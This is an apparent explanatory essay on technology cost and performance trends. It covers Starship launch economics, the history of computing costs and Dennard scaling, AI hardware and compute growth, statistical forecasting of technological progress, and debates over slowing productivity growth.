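SpaceX had caught three boosters on earlier flights, but no upper stage has yet flown to orbit twice. Engineers still have to find out how much repair the heat shield and engines need, the problem that ruined the Shuttle's economics. Lausson (2026), in *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours*, reports that the next flight will be on 16 December at the earliest. A gap of 33 days would be the shortest yet between two Starship flights.

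Jones, Arredondo and colleagues calculated what Starship might cost if SpaceX could use each vehicle ten times. In one scenario the vehicle costs $100 million to build, and each flight adds $35 million for propellant, maintenance and ground work. They give a final cost of $233 per kilogram, but by then they have written off the vehicle completely. Sharing its cost equally among the ten flights gives

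($100 million + 10 × $35 million) / (10 × 150,000 kg) = $300 per kg.

If each flight added only $20 million in costs, the result would be $200 per kilogram. A working Starship that flies full could therefore reach $273, and this supports the 2040 forecast better than the experience curve does. But this is SpaceX's cost for one rocket, whereas the forecast is a world average.

SpaceX's own target is lower still, at $10 to $100 per kilogram, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship*. That assumes a vehicle costing about $90 million makes 100 flights. With a 150-tonne payload, construction would then cost $6 per kilogram, and Starship's 5,000 or so tonnes of propellant would add another $6 at Shubov's price. The total of $12, which excludes launch-site wages, makes the lower end of the target impossible at that payload.

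These figures also exclude the more than $15 billion that SpaceX has spent on development. Recovering that sum over 1,000 full flights would add $100 per kilogram. SpaceX's stock market filing lists delays to Starship, or a failure to fly and reuse it often enough, first among its risks, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX's IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company's Financials* (2026).

Starship also needs enough payload to fill it. The Starlink satellites on the two orbital flights weigh up to 2 tonnes each, so each flight carried at most about 52 tonnes, a third of the planned capacity. SpaceX says up to 60 will eventually fit, according to The Standard's *SpaceX spending on Starship tops 15 billion*. Jones, Arredondo and colleagues compare Starship with the Airbus A380, a very large airliner that lost out to smaller aircraft because airlines could not fill it on enough routes. Launching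 the 32,000 tonnes forecast for 2040 would take about 213 full Starship flights that year. Falcon 9 already flies nearly that often, so it may be harder to find the payload than to launch it.

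## Why did computing improve so much faster than transport?

The average cost of launching a kilogram into orbit fell by a factor of about 22 between 1960 and 2025, while the cost of computation fell by a factor of nearly 3 trillion between 1945 and 2006. The computing figure follows from economist William Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), which compares more than 200 ways of calculating, from pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006.

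Nordhaus's unit of computing power is roughly the speed of a person who takes 7 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. Before the Second World War, the best machines were only 10 to 100 times faster than such a person, and the cost of a calculation had barely fallen in a century. Progress sped up in about 1944, as engineers began to replace mechanical calculators with electronic computers. The table converts Nordhaus's estimates into ordinary percentages.

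| Period | Yearly fall in cost, after inflation | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | Less than 1% | More than a century |
| 1945–1955 | 36% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 35% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 30% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 19% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 52% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 46% | 1.1 years |

Even in the slowest of the later decades, computing improved quickly by the standards of other industries. In the half-century after electricity came into use, its price fell by about 6% a year relative to wages, compared with about 37% for computation after the Second World War. But the rate of decline varied greatly. A forecaster who extended the 1975–1985 rate would have expected costs to fall about 9-fold from 1985 to 1995, when they fell about 1,700-fold.

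To cover such a long period, Nordhaus had to join several speed tests, so errors could have built up. As a check, a colleague ran a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a 1.7 GHz Dell computer. By this test, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person, close to the index's figure of 410 billion. The data from before 1945 are much rougher. The index also measures only calculation, and people use cheap calculations for less valuable purposes, so the benefit to users grew far less than a trillion-fold.

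### Moore's two forecasts

Computation was already getting rapidly cheaper before anyone made an integrated circuit, so Moore's law describes only part of this history. Adding components to a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging over more of them, but it also makes a defect that ruins the chip more likely. At any given time, therefore, a certain number of components per chip minimizes the cost of each component. Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, put that number at 50 in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). He said it had roughly doubled every year and expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.

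Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, worked out where the gains had come from. The most complex chips had about 65,000 times as many components as in 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer designs that wasted less space. Moore thought such designs could yield at most another factor of four, so he predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. Nordhaus makes the common mistake of giving Moore's revised figure as 18 months.

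Moore's revised forecast held far longer than he had reason to expect. The first commercial microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's B200, an AI processor announced in 2024, has 208 billion. That is 26.4 doublings in 53 years, or one every two years. Unlike Stine, who had extended his speed curve without knowing what would keep it rising, Moore separated the sources of past growth and asked which could continue.

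### Dennard scaling

Smaller transistors were also faster and used less energy. In 1974 Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues explained how to shrink them without making chips hotter. Suppose engineers divide all of a transistor's dimensions, and its voltage, by the same factor S. The lecture slides *CMOS VLSI Design* set out the results, which follow in a few steps:

1. Each transistor takes up 1/S² of its former area, so S² times as many fit on a chip.
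2. Its capacitance, the amount of charge it stores per volt, falls by a factor of S. The voltage falls by S too, so the transistor needs S² times less charge to switch.
3. The current that supplies this charge falls only by S, so the transistor switches S times faster.
4. The energy of each switch is proportional to capacitance × voltage², so it falls by S³.
5. Power is energy per switch multiplied by switches per second, so each transistor uses S² times less power.

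The chip has S² times as many transistors, each using 1/S² of the power, so the power per unit of area stays the same. S was about 1.4 for a typical new generation of chips. The table shows the effect of one generation, and what happens if the voltage cannot fall. The second case comes from *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006).

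| Change per generation | Voltage falls with size | Voltage stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | × 2 | × 2 |
| Switching speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Energy per switch | × 0.35 | × 0.7 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| Power per unit of area | × 1 | × 2 |

As long as the voltage could fall, chip designers did not have to choose between speed, energy use and cost. Aircraft designers faced a trade-off because flying faster than about Mach 0.85 increased drag, fuel use and fares.

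### Why clock speeds stopped rising

A processor's clock speed is the number of basic steps it takes per second. Intel's first microprocessor ran at 740 kilohertz in 1971, and its fastest processor in 2004 ran at 3.8 gigahertz, so clock speed doubled every 2.7 years on average. On that trend, processors would have reached about 670 gigahertz by 2024. The fastest desktop processor that year reached 6.2 gigahertz only in short bursts.

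Voltage was the main obstacle. A transistor switches on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold, but a little current leaks through even when it is off. Lowering the threshold by a tenth of a volt makes the leakage about ten times worse in a hot chip. The leakage depends on the thermal energy of electrons, which does not shrink with the transistor. Engineers could lower only the supply voltage, but this makes the transistor slower. Dennard and colleagues place the limit at the 90-nanometre generation of chips, which ran at 1 to 1.2 volts. An article in ACM Queue warned that leakage was approaching half of a chip's total power, at which point lowering the voltage further would make no sense.

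The insulating layer under the gate had also become too thin. According to Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), a layer less than seven atoms thick leaks a significant current. Manufacturers solved this in 2007 by switching to materials such as hafnium oxide, but the voltage still could not fall much below one volt.

The earlier rise in clock speed did not depend on Dennard scaling alone. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues show in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that clock speeds doubled with each generation, faster than transistors improved, partly because designers gave the processor less to do in each step. Voltage also stayed at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, which was possible because a switch to a more efficient type of circuit had saved enough power. Power per unit of area rose about 30-fold over roughly two decades, until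 cooling became a serious constraint. So some of the rapid growth in clock speed came from using up spare cooling capacity, which engineers could do only once.

### Cores, specialised chips and packaging

Clock speed levelled off around 2005, as airliner speed had around 1960. But the number of transistors that could fit on a chip kept doubling every few years, and designers used many of them to put several processors, or cores, on one chip.

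The power a circuit uses is roughly proportional to its clock speed multiplied by the square of its voltage. If running a core 20% slower allows its voltage to fall by 20%, its power falls to 0.8³, or 51%, of its original level. Two such cores use about the same power as the original and do 60% more work. Dennard and colleagues calculated that after two more generations of shrinking, a chip could hold four times as many processors, each about 32% faster, without using more power. That would multiply total performance by 5.3, compared with 8 under the old scaling rule.

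Adding cores speeds up a program only if the work can be divided between them. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, 16 cores make it only 6.4 times faster, and no number of cores can make it more than 10 times faster. Graphics and AI suit parallel processing much better than most office software does, because they consist largely of the same simple calculation repeated on different numbers.

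Specialised chips save energy by leaving out general-purpose circuitry. AI processors have circuits that multiply whole grids of numbers at once, and they store each number with fewer digits. Packaging has helped too. Manufacturing equipment limits a single piece of silicon to about 850 square millimetres, so companies now join several pieces together and place memory beside them, which reduces the energy used to move data. The table uses Nvidia's published specifications for three AI processors.

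| | V100 (2017) | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pieces of silicon | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Transistors per piece (billions) | 21 | 80 | 104 |
| 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | 125 | 989 | 2,250 |
| Power (watts) | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Operations per joule (trillions) | 0.42 | 1.4 | 2.25 |

All of these pieces of silicon are close to the maximum size, so the second row roughly tracks transistor density, which doubled about every three years. The total number of transistors in the package doubled about every two years, but only because the B200 has two pieces. Performance rose 18-fold. Higher power use accounts for a factor of 3.3, and better energy efficiency accounts for the remaining factor of 5.4, so efficiency doubled about every three years.

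### Moving a person and moving a bit

Computers could improve so much because information does not need any particular amount of matter. A bit can be a hole in a punched card or a few electrons on a chip. But an airline passenger with luggage weighs about 100 kilograms whatever the state of technology, and needs a seat, a pressurised cabin and enough lift to stay in the air. Halving an airliner's length, width and height would leave room for only an eighth as many people.

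ENIAC used about 150 kilowatts and performed 5,000 additions a second, or about 30 joules per addition. Nvidia's B200 chip uses about 70 trillion times less energy per operation, though its numbers are much less precise. Airliners became about 70% more fuel-efficient in the forty years to the late 1990s, a factor of little more than three. They also have less room for improvement. A modern jet engine turns nearly 40% of its fuel's energy into useful work propelling the aircraft, so even a perfect engine would reduce fuel use by only about 60%. Trains in airless tubes would avoid most air resistance, but building the tubes would add to the cost.

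Computing has a physical limit as well. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

E = k × T × ln 2 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature, here 300 kelvin, or about room temperature. Each of the B200's operations uses about 150 million times as much. But one operation involves many transistors. If it takes about 3,000 switching events, each event uses roughly 50,000 times the Landauer limit.

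Ordinary chips could not reach the Landauer limit, because random thermal motion would keep flipping their bits. If each switch uses energy E, the chance of such an error is roughly e^(−E/kT) per switch. A chip with 100 billion transistors that each switch a billion times a second makes about 3 × 10²⁷ switches a year. Keeping errors to about one a year therefore requires about 63 × kT per switch, or 90 times the Landauer limit.

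On these rough figures, energy efficiency could improve by another factor of about 500, which would take about 25 years at the recent rate. Charging the wires between transistors also uses energy, so the practical limit may be closer. Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased any could in principle go below it, but nobody has built a competitive one.

### Why some technologies improve faster than others

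Physical size is also part of the general theory of why technologies improve at different rates in Basnet and Magee (2016), *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*. Many machines work better when they are larger. A furnace's capacity depends on its volume, while its cost depends mostly on its surface area, so making it 10% larger in every direction improves capacity per dollar by about 10%. Computation per second in a given volume is inversely proportional to the cube of transistor size, so making transistors 10% smaller raises it by about 37%. Transistors also had a lot of room to shrink because they started out enormous compared with atoms, whereas furnaces and engines can grow only so far before they become impractical.

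The other part of the theory concerns how strongly a machine's components affect one another. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009; final version 2011) models invention as trial and error. In the model, changing one component also changes the cost of the components linked to it. Inventors pick a component at random, try new versions of it and everything linked to it, and keep the change only if the group's total cost falls.

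Links make success much rarer. Suppose that the cost of each new version is a random number between 0 and 1, and that the present components cost 0.1 each. A random change to an independent component has a 10% chance of being cheaper. For a group of three linked components, the total has to be below 0.3, and the chance of that is

0.3³ / 6 = 0.45%.

Over many attempts, cost follows an experience curve, with attempts in place of cumulative output:

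cost ∝ attempts^(−1/(γd)),

where d is the number of components that each change affects and γ measures how hard a single component is to improve. If γ is 1, the learning rate is 50% when each component affects only itself, 29% when a change affects two components, and 21% when it affects three. The last figure is close to the 20% that researchers have found for aeroplanes and solar panels, but the model does not show that either has a d of three. If components differ in their number of links, the most entangled one eventually holds back the whole machine, and costs fall in occasional jumps.

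Basnet and Magee combined the two ideas in one equation:

yearly improvement = K × A / d.

A is the effect of size, about 3 for chips and 1 for furnaces, and d again represents links between components. K is the growth rate of the stock of useful ideas, assumed to be the same for every technology. In the model, new ideas are combinations of basic ones, and n basic ideas allow only 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, so five allow 31. In simulations that began with five basic ideas, progress stalled repeatedly unless science supplied new basic ideas quickly enough.

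*Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) tested the prediction about links on 27 technologies that had improved by between 3% and 65% a year. In the 100 most-cited patents in each field, it counted six words, including "prevent", "fail" and "overcome", that inventors tend to use when they describe one part interfering with another. These words appeared most often in aircraft patents. Fields where they appeared less often tended to improve faster, with a correlation of 0.56 between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count.

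A correlation of 0.56 accounts for only about 31% of the variation between fields. The word count is also a crude measure, and slow progress might cause patents to mention more problems, rather than the reverse. The fields with the lowest counts were medical scanners, superconductors and a type of 3D printing, not computer chips. Differences in size effects cannot explain the whole gap either. A technology with an A of 3 would improve three times as fast as one with an A of 1, but the observed rates differ by a factor of more than twenty.

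Engineering practice supports the theory more strongly than the word count does. Basnet and Magee cite the engineer Daniel Whitney, who argued that machines that carry power are harder to divide into independent parts than chips that carry information. High power produces heat and vibration throughout a machine, and designers give one part several jobs to save weight. The larger, more efficient engines that Boeing fitted to its 737, for example, changed how the aircraft handled. Chip designers can usually change one block of circuits without disturbing the rest, because signals carry so little power. This has been less true since about 2005, because all the circuits on a chip share the same limited supply of power and cooling. Improvement has also slowed since then, as we should expect if the theory is right.

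### Better chips and more spending

Growth in clock speeds slowed before the decline in users' computing costs did. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, accounted for new types of chip and cloud computing and found that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s. Prices for Nvidia's processors suggest a similar slowdown. A V100 cost roughly $10,000 and a B200 roughly $35,000, but computation per dollar still rose about fivefold in seven years, before inflation. That is about 26% a year, compared with more than 100% a year in the fastest decade in Nordhaus's data. Chip companies have needed more and more researchers to achieve even this.

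AI developers have increased their use of computation much faster than chips have improved. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of charts that the research group updated on 5 November 2026, reports that the computation used to train leading language models is growing fivefold each year. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold. Performance per chip has grown by only 36% a year, according to Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. If all three rates describe the same period, then

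5 / 1.36 ≈ 3.7,

so developers must increase the number of chips, or the time for which they run them, nearly fourfold every year. Specialised circuits and less precise numbers add to the 36%, but even the 51% a year between the V100 and the B200 leaves a factor of 3.3. Most of the growth in training computation therefore comes from spending more.

Spending cannot grow at that rate for long. If training computation grows fivefold a year and the world's supply of AI computing power grows 2.5-fold, the share needed for one training run will double every year. If one run uses 1% of the supply, a run less than seven years later would need all of it.

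Software has improved faster than hardware. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of using AI to reach a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Better algorithms account for a factor of about 3, which leaves a factor of 1.7 to 3.3 for better hardware and economic forces such as competition. Like Moore's law, this trend describes the cost of a fixed result. Total spending can still rise, because customers want better results and use AI more.

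### The memory shortage of 2026

Demand for AI has also made some older products more expensive. Data centres need large amounts of memory, and manufacturers cannot quickly increase production because a new factory takes years to build. The resulting shortage has raised the price of memory and therefore the cost of making phones and personal computers.

Memory technology has kept improving. In 2026 manufacturers began mass-producing a new generation of stacked memory for AI processors, with twice as many data connections as the previous one. Memory prices rose that year, so a forecaster who measured progress only by price would wrongly conclude that the technology had gotten worse. Prices also rose sharply in 2016–2018, then fell in 2019 as supply caught up with demand.

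## How accurately does a technology's past rate predict its future?

The recent rises in memory prices show that even a fast-improving technology can depart from its trend. The best evidence of how far technologies usually depart from their trends comes from hindcasts, in which researchers apply a forecasting method to old data and compare its forecasts with what happened later.

### A trend with random shocks

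Farmer and Lafond treat the cost of a technology as a random walk with a drift. If y is the natural logarithm of cost, then each year

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t),

where μ is the average yearly change and n is a random shock with a standard deviation of K. A K of 0.15 means that cost typically ends the year about 15% above or below the level that the trend alone would give.

In this model, the shocks are permanent. A forecaster could instead draw a straight line through the logarithms of past costs and assume that cost will return to the line after a bad year. Farmer and Lafond got more accurate forecasts, especially over short periods, by starting from the latest cost and assuming that the effect of a bad year would last.

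Suppose the forecaster measures the average rate over the past m years and projects it τ years ahead. The forecast can then go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate, which contributes K² × τ to the variance of the error. Past shocks have also distorted the measured rate, and the forecaster repeats that mistake in every future year, which contributes K² × τ²/m. Together they give

variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m).

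For example, if a technology's cost has fallen by 10% a year for 20 years and its K is 0.15, the central forecast for 20 years ahead is 0.9²⁰, or 12% of today's cost. The variance is 0.0225 × (20 + 400/20) = 0.9, so the standard deviation is 0.95. Because y is a logarithm, one standard deviation means multiplying or dividing the cost by e^0.95, or about 2.6. The future cost therefore has about a two in three chance of being between 5% and 31% of today's cost.

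In practice the shocks are correlated, and good years tend to cluster, so the shocks cancel out less than independent ones would. If a fraction θ of each year's shock carries over into the next, the variance rises by a factor of about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²) (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*). Farmer and Lafond's preferred θ of 0.63 nearly doubles it. The table shows the one-standard-deviation band in the example for different amounts of past data.

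| Years of past data | Independent shocks | Correlated shocks (θ = 0.63) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% to 54% | 2% to 87% |
| 20 | 5% to 31% | 3% to 44% |
| Unlimited | 6% to 24% | 5% to 30% |

With 20 years of data, the chance that the technology will cost more in 20 years than it does today is about 1% without correlation and 5% with it. Even a forecaster who knew the true rate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. When a forecast covers more years than the data, errors in the measured rate matter more than new shocks. This would have been the case for someone in 1972 who used twelve years of launch costs to forecast 1990.

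### How well the formula did

Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar modules, beer and many industrial chemicals. They made 6,391 forecasts, each based on six years of costs and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon almost exactly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they would be if the shocks were independent.

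Correlated shocks may not fully explain the larger errors. Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it made the predicted errors match the observed ones. When they estimated θ directly from the cost series, the average was only about 0.25. The series are too short to settle the matter, and some of the extra error could come from changes in the underlying rate. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress also tended to be slightly slower than forecast, as we would expect if some technologies were starting to level off.

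Technologies that improved quickly also had larger shocks. On average, K was about 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. A forecast for a fast-improving technology such as DNA sequencing therefore has a much wider band than one for milk.

Farmer and Lafond also used solar module prices up to 2013 to forecast future prices. They estimated a 5% chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. Their figures imply a central forecast for 2024 of about $0.27 per watt in 2013 dollars, with a 95% range of roughly $0.06 to $1.25. By late 2024, Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for about $0.10 per watt, or less than $0.08 in 2013 dollars, partly because they had built too many factories. That price was within the forecast range but near the bottom.

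### Wright's law against Moore's law

Other variables might predict a technology's cost better than the date. Nagy and colleagues compared six laws for predicting cost on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data.

| Law | What cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative output | Best overall |
| Wright, one year's delay | Last year's cumulative output | Similar to Wright |
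| Moore | Date | Close to Wright, slightly worse at long horizons |
| Goddard | Annual output | Worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and annual output | Worse at long horizons |
| Nordhaus | Date and cumulative output | Good fit to the past, poor forecasts |

The difference in forecast error between Wright's law and Moore's law was of borderline statistical significance. Errors differed about ten times more between technologies than between laws, so the technology being forecast matters much more than the formula used. The typical error was also large. For solar electricity, Nagy and colleagues expected their forecasts to be off by a factor of about two after 11 years and five after 21.

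In hindcasts on 51 technologies, Lafond and colleagues gave Wright's law a further advantage by supplying each industry's actual future output, which a real forecaster would have to guess. Wright's law still did only slightly better than Moore's law. When they applied both laws to solar modules and assumed that output would keep growing at its past rate, the central forecasts were almost identical.

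Cumulative output grows so smoothly that knowing it adds little to knowing the date. If an industry's annual output grows by an average of 10% a year, but that rate typically varies by 20 percentage points, Lafond and colleagues' formula implies that the growth rate of its cumulative output varies by only about 4.5 points.

The choice of law matters much more to a government that wants to make a technology cheaper by buying more of it. Under Wright's law this should work, but the correlation between output and cost does not prove it, because falling prices also lead people to buy more. The Second World War provided a better test, because military need rather than price determined how much the United States produced. Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Farmer studied that period and attributed the fall in costs about equally to experience and to the passage of time.

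Trend models also compare well with experts. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades experts' forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. In 2021 Jing Meng and colleagues compared experts' and models' forecasts of what energy technologies would cost in 2019. The models did better, though nearly all the forecasts underestimated progress.

### Newer tests of timing and diffusion

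Farmer and Lafond expected that adding data on production, research and patents would improve their forecasts, but a recent study of electronic components suggests that such improvement may be difficult. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used 1.74 million product records from two distributors' catalogues to track the leading products on measures such as memory speed. They counted an advance whenever the leading level rose by more than about 26% between one year of data and the next.

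In a detailed sample of 29 measures, 49 of the 63 bursts of progress lasted a single year. M'Hamdi and Jeong tried to predict advances in 204 measures, starting with a simple model that used only the past record of the leading products. Adding twenty facts about the wider market, such as the number of products and the competition between manufacturers, made the predictions worse in 15 of 19 test years. When the larger model predicted an average 35% chance of an advance, one followed only 10% of the time, about the same as the average for all years. The catalogues contain no prices or sales, which might be more informative. But the result suggests that a long-run average rate can be useful even when nobody can tell in which year the next advance will come.

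*Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025), a chapter for a Santa Fe Institute book, reviews a decade of these models. It also covers diffusion, the spread of a technology among users, which often follows an S-curve. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) fitted S-curves to 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. They report that forecasts were typically accurate to within a factor of two, even decades ahead and when the technology had reached only 5% of its final level.

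This is more accurate than a forecast based only on a single technology's early data would be, because Wagenvoort and colleagues also used the typical shape of other technologies' curves. But all 120 technologies had matured, and a forecaster today cannot be sure that a young technology will. The uncertainty is also much larger than a factor of two for a technology that is still growing. The team's 90% range for the world's solar electricity generation in 2050 is 18,000 to 290,000 terawatt-hours.

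### Sudden jumps

Sudden breakthroughs are very unlikely under the random-walk model. In the example with a K of 0.15, gaining an extra ten years of progress in one year would require a shock of seven standard deviations, which has a probability of about one in a trillion. Farmer and Lafond found little sign of such shocks in their cost data, but other records contain them.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. Each jump was measured by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it represented, as with the 1956 airspeed record. A jump was called large if it represented at least 100 years of progress, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the departure from it obvious.

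Of the 38 trends, 20 had a jump of at least ten years and 15 had a large one. Only 12 had a jump that was both large and robust, and just ten events produced all of these. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes them:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship Great Eastern
- the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
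- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the intercontinental missile
- a superconductor that worked at a much higher temperature than earlier ones

The figure of 12 in 38, or 32%, is too high for technologies in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. A forum post, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, counted big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guessed that about a third of those 12 would meet the stricter AI Impacts standard, which would be 8% of the 50.

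Some jumps came from the choice of measure. Aircraft speeds rose fairly steadily after 1903, but no aeroplane could cross the Atlantic nonstop until 1919. The first to do so averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so the transatlantic speed record jumped even though aircraft had improved gradually. Missiles produced a similar jump in 1957, because a ballistic missile must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, far faster than any aircraft. Grace points out that someone who compared the trends for rockets and aircraft could have predicted this jump.

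The choice of trend line can matter even more than it did for the airspeed record. The Great Eastern, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, a jump equal to about 400 years of progress on an exponential trend. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that reached infinity in the late 1860s, much as Stine's speed curve did in 1982. On that curve, the jump equaled only 11 to 13 years of progress. The ship lost money, and on many measures nobody built a larger one for forty years.

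### Which technologies are missing from the data?

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that had not clearly improved, including nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol and gas pipelines. That was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but it relied on hindsight, because they judged each technology on its whole history. A forecaster halfway through would not have known which trends would last. The hindcasts therefore show the likely error for a technology that keeps improving, but leave out much of the risk that it will stop.

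The original 66 technologies were not a random sample either. Researchers tend to publish cost curves for products that became cheaper and sold well, and failed products rarely leave decades of data. Lafond and colleagues took their data from the same sources and admit to "a strong sample bias". Of the 53 technologies in the hindcasts, 39 are chemicals or metals, many of them from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book. Output rarely fell in Nagy and colleagues' data, so their test provides little evidence about declining industries. INET Oxford, the institute that published much of this research, has announced a programme to collect better data on energy technologies and AI.

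The data contain some broken trends, and the observed errors include their effects. Farmer and Lafond repeated their test many times, removing a random half of the technologies each time, and the errors grew in the same way. This shows that no small group of technologies produced the result, but it cannot correct for technologies that were never in the data.

### A forecast of airliner speed made in 1965

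We can apply the formula to airliner speed, one of the missing cases. The AI Impacts data on Atlantic crossings by aircraft give speeds of 106 knots in 1919, 174 in 1938 and 288 in 1945. If we add the Boeing 707's cruising speed of 525 knots for 1965, average growth is 3.5% a year and K is about 0.08. These figures are rough because the 1919 aircraft was a modified bomber and K is estimated from only four points.

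The central forecast for 1985 is about 1,050 knots, with a one-standard-deviation band from 700 to 1,600. Airliners in 1985 cruised at about 490 knots. The formula gives a 3% to 10% chance of a speed that low, depending on how correlated the shocks are. A forecaster in 1965 would have had some warning that progress might stop, but no reason to expect it. The central forecast for 2026 is about 4,400 knots, nine times the actual speed, though that horizon is three times as long as any in the main hindcasts.

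Using data from different years would have changed the forecast greatly. Farmer and Lafond found that longer records gave better forecasts on average, but here a short one would have done better. Airliner speed hardly changed between 1960 and 1965, so a forecaster who used only those five years would have correctly predicted almost no growth. In 1960, the same method would have failed badly, because airliners had gone from about 300 knots in 1955 to 525 in 1960, and extending that rate gives about 4,900 knots by 1980.

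The formula contains no physical limits, so the forecaster would have had to add what engineers already knew about drag near the speed of sound. Farmer and Lafond do something similar for coal power. Fuel made up about 40% of the cost of coal-fired electricity, and its price had shown no long-term fall. Even if the power stations became free, the electricity could become only about 60% cheaper unless they used fuel more efficiently. Solar modules become that much cheaper in about nine years at their past rate.

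Engineers did build an airliner, the 1,150-knot Concorde, that was faster than the formula's central forecast for 1985. But the forecast was wrong for ordinary service because few airlines wanted to pay for that speed. The method would probably have worked better on operating costs, the kind of measure Farmer and Lafond designed it for, because those kept falling after speeds levelled off.

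## Has progress slowed across the whole economy?

Airliners stopped getting faster around 1960, and Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argues that other technologies mostly did not make up for the effect on living standards. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he attributes the rapid growth of 1870–1970 to a group of great inventions, above all electricity and the internal combustion engine. He writes that many of them "could happen only once". Joel Mokyr quotes and disputes this passage in *The Past and the Future of Innovation* (2017).

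### Two versions of the low-hanging fruit argument

The low-hanging fruit argument is that the easiest and most valuable inventions came first. Gordon's version is that many improvements have a natural end. In a 2017 debate with Mokyr on Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's website, he recalled that newborns once had a 25% chance of dying within a year. The American rate is now about 0.55%. Preventing every remaining infant death would save five or six children per thousand, compared with the 245 or so saved by earlier progress. Similarly, a household can gain running water or central heating only once.

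Gordon said in the debate that the American economy grew by nearly 4% a year from 1870 to 1970, by about 3% from 1970 to 2006, and by only 1.3% over the following decade. He thinks computers gave productivity a second, smaller boost in the late 1990s and early 2000s. In his view, offices, shops, schools and hospitals were using much the same methods in 2017 as ten years earlier.

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, popularised the phrase "low-hanging fruit" in *The Great Stagnation* (2011). His list extends beyond technology to include free land and the many clever children who had never been to secondary school. He pointed out that the median American family's income, after inflation, more than doubled between 1947 and 1973 but rose by only 22% over the next 31 years.

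Cowen also thinks the plateau is temporary. He predicts in his subtitle that America "Will (Eventually) Feel Better", and in late 2020 he suggested that the recovery might have begun, partly because of the new mRNA vaccines. Gordon and Cowen agree about much of the past, but their arguments lead to different forecasts. Gordon's implies that slow growth will continue, and he has forecast a specific rate. Cowen's allows for a recovery at an unknown date, which makes it hard to prove wrong.

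### The productivity figures

The table shows total factor productivity growth in the United States. Gordon's estimates cover the whole economy, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimates cover private business outside farming, so small differences between the two mean little.

| Period | Yearly growth | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| 1890–1920 | About 0.5% | Gordon |
| 1920–1970 | 1.9% | Gordon |
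| 1970–1994 | 0.6% | Gordon |
| 1994–2004 | 1.0% | Gordon |
| 2004–2014 | 0.4% | Gordon |
| 1990–2000 | 0.9% | BLS |
| 2000–2007 | 1.3% | BLS |
| 2007–2019 | 0.6% | BLS |
| 2019–2025 | 1.0% | BLS |

If productivity grows 1.9% a year, the same labour and capital produce about 2.5 times as much after fifty years. At Gordon's average rate for 1970–2014, a little over 0.6%, they produce about 1.4 times as much.

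Progress by this measure has clearly slowed since the middle of the twentieth century, but growth since 2019 has been slightly faster than in the 1990s. Much of the pessimistic literature dates from the decade after 2004, when growth was weak, and growth has at least partly recovered since then.

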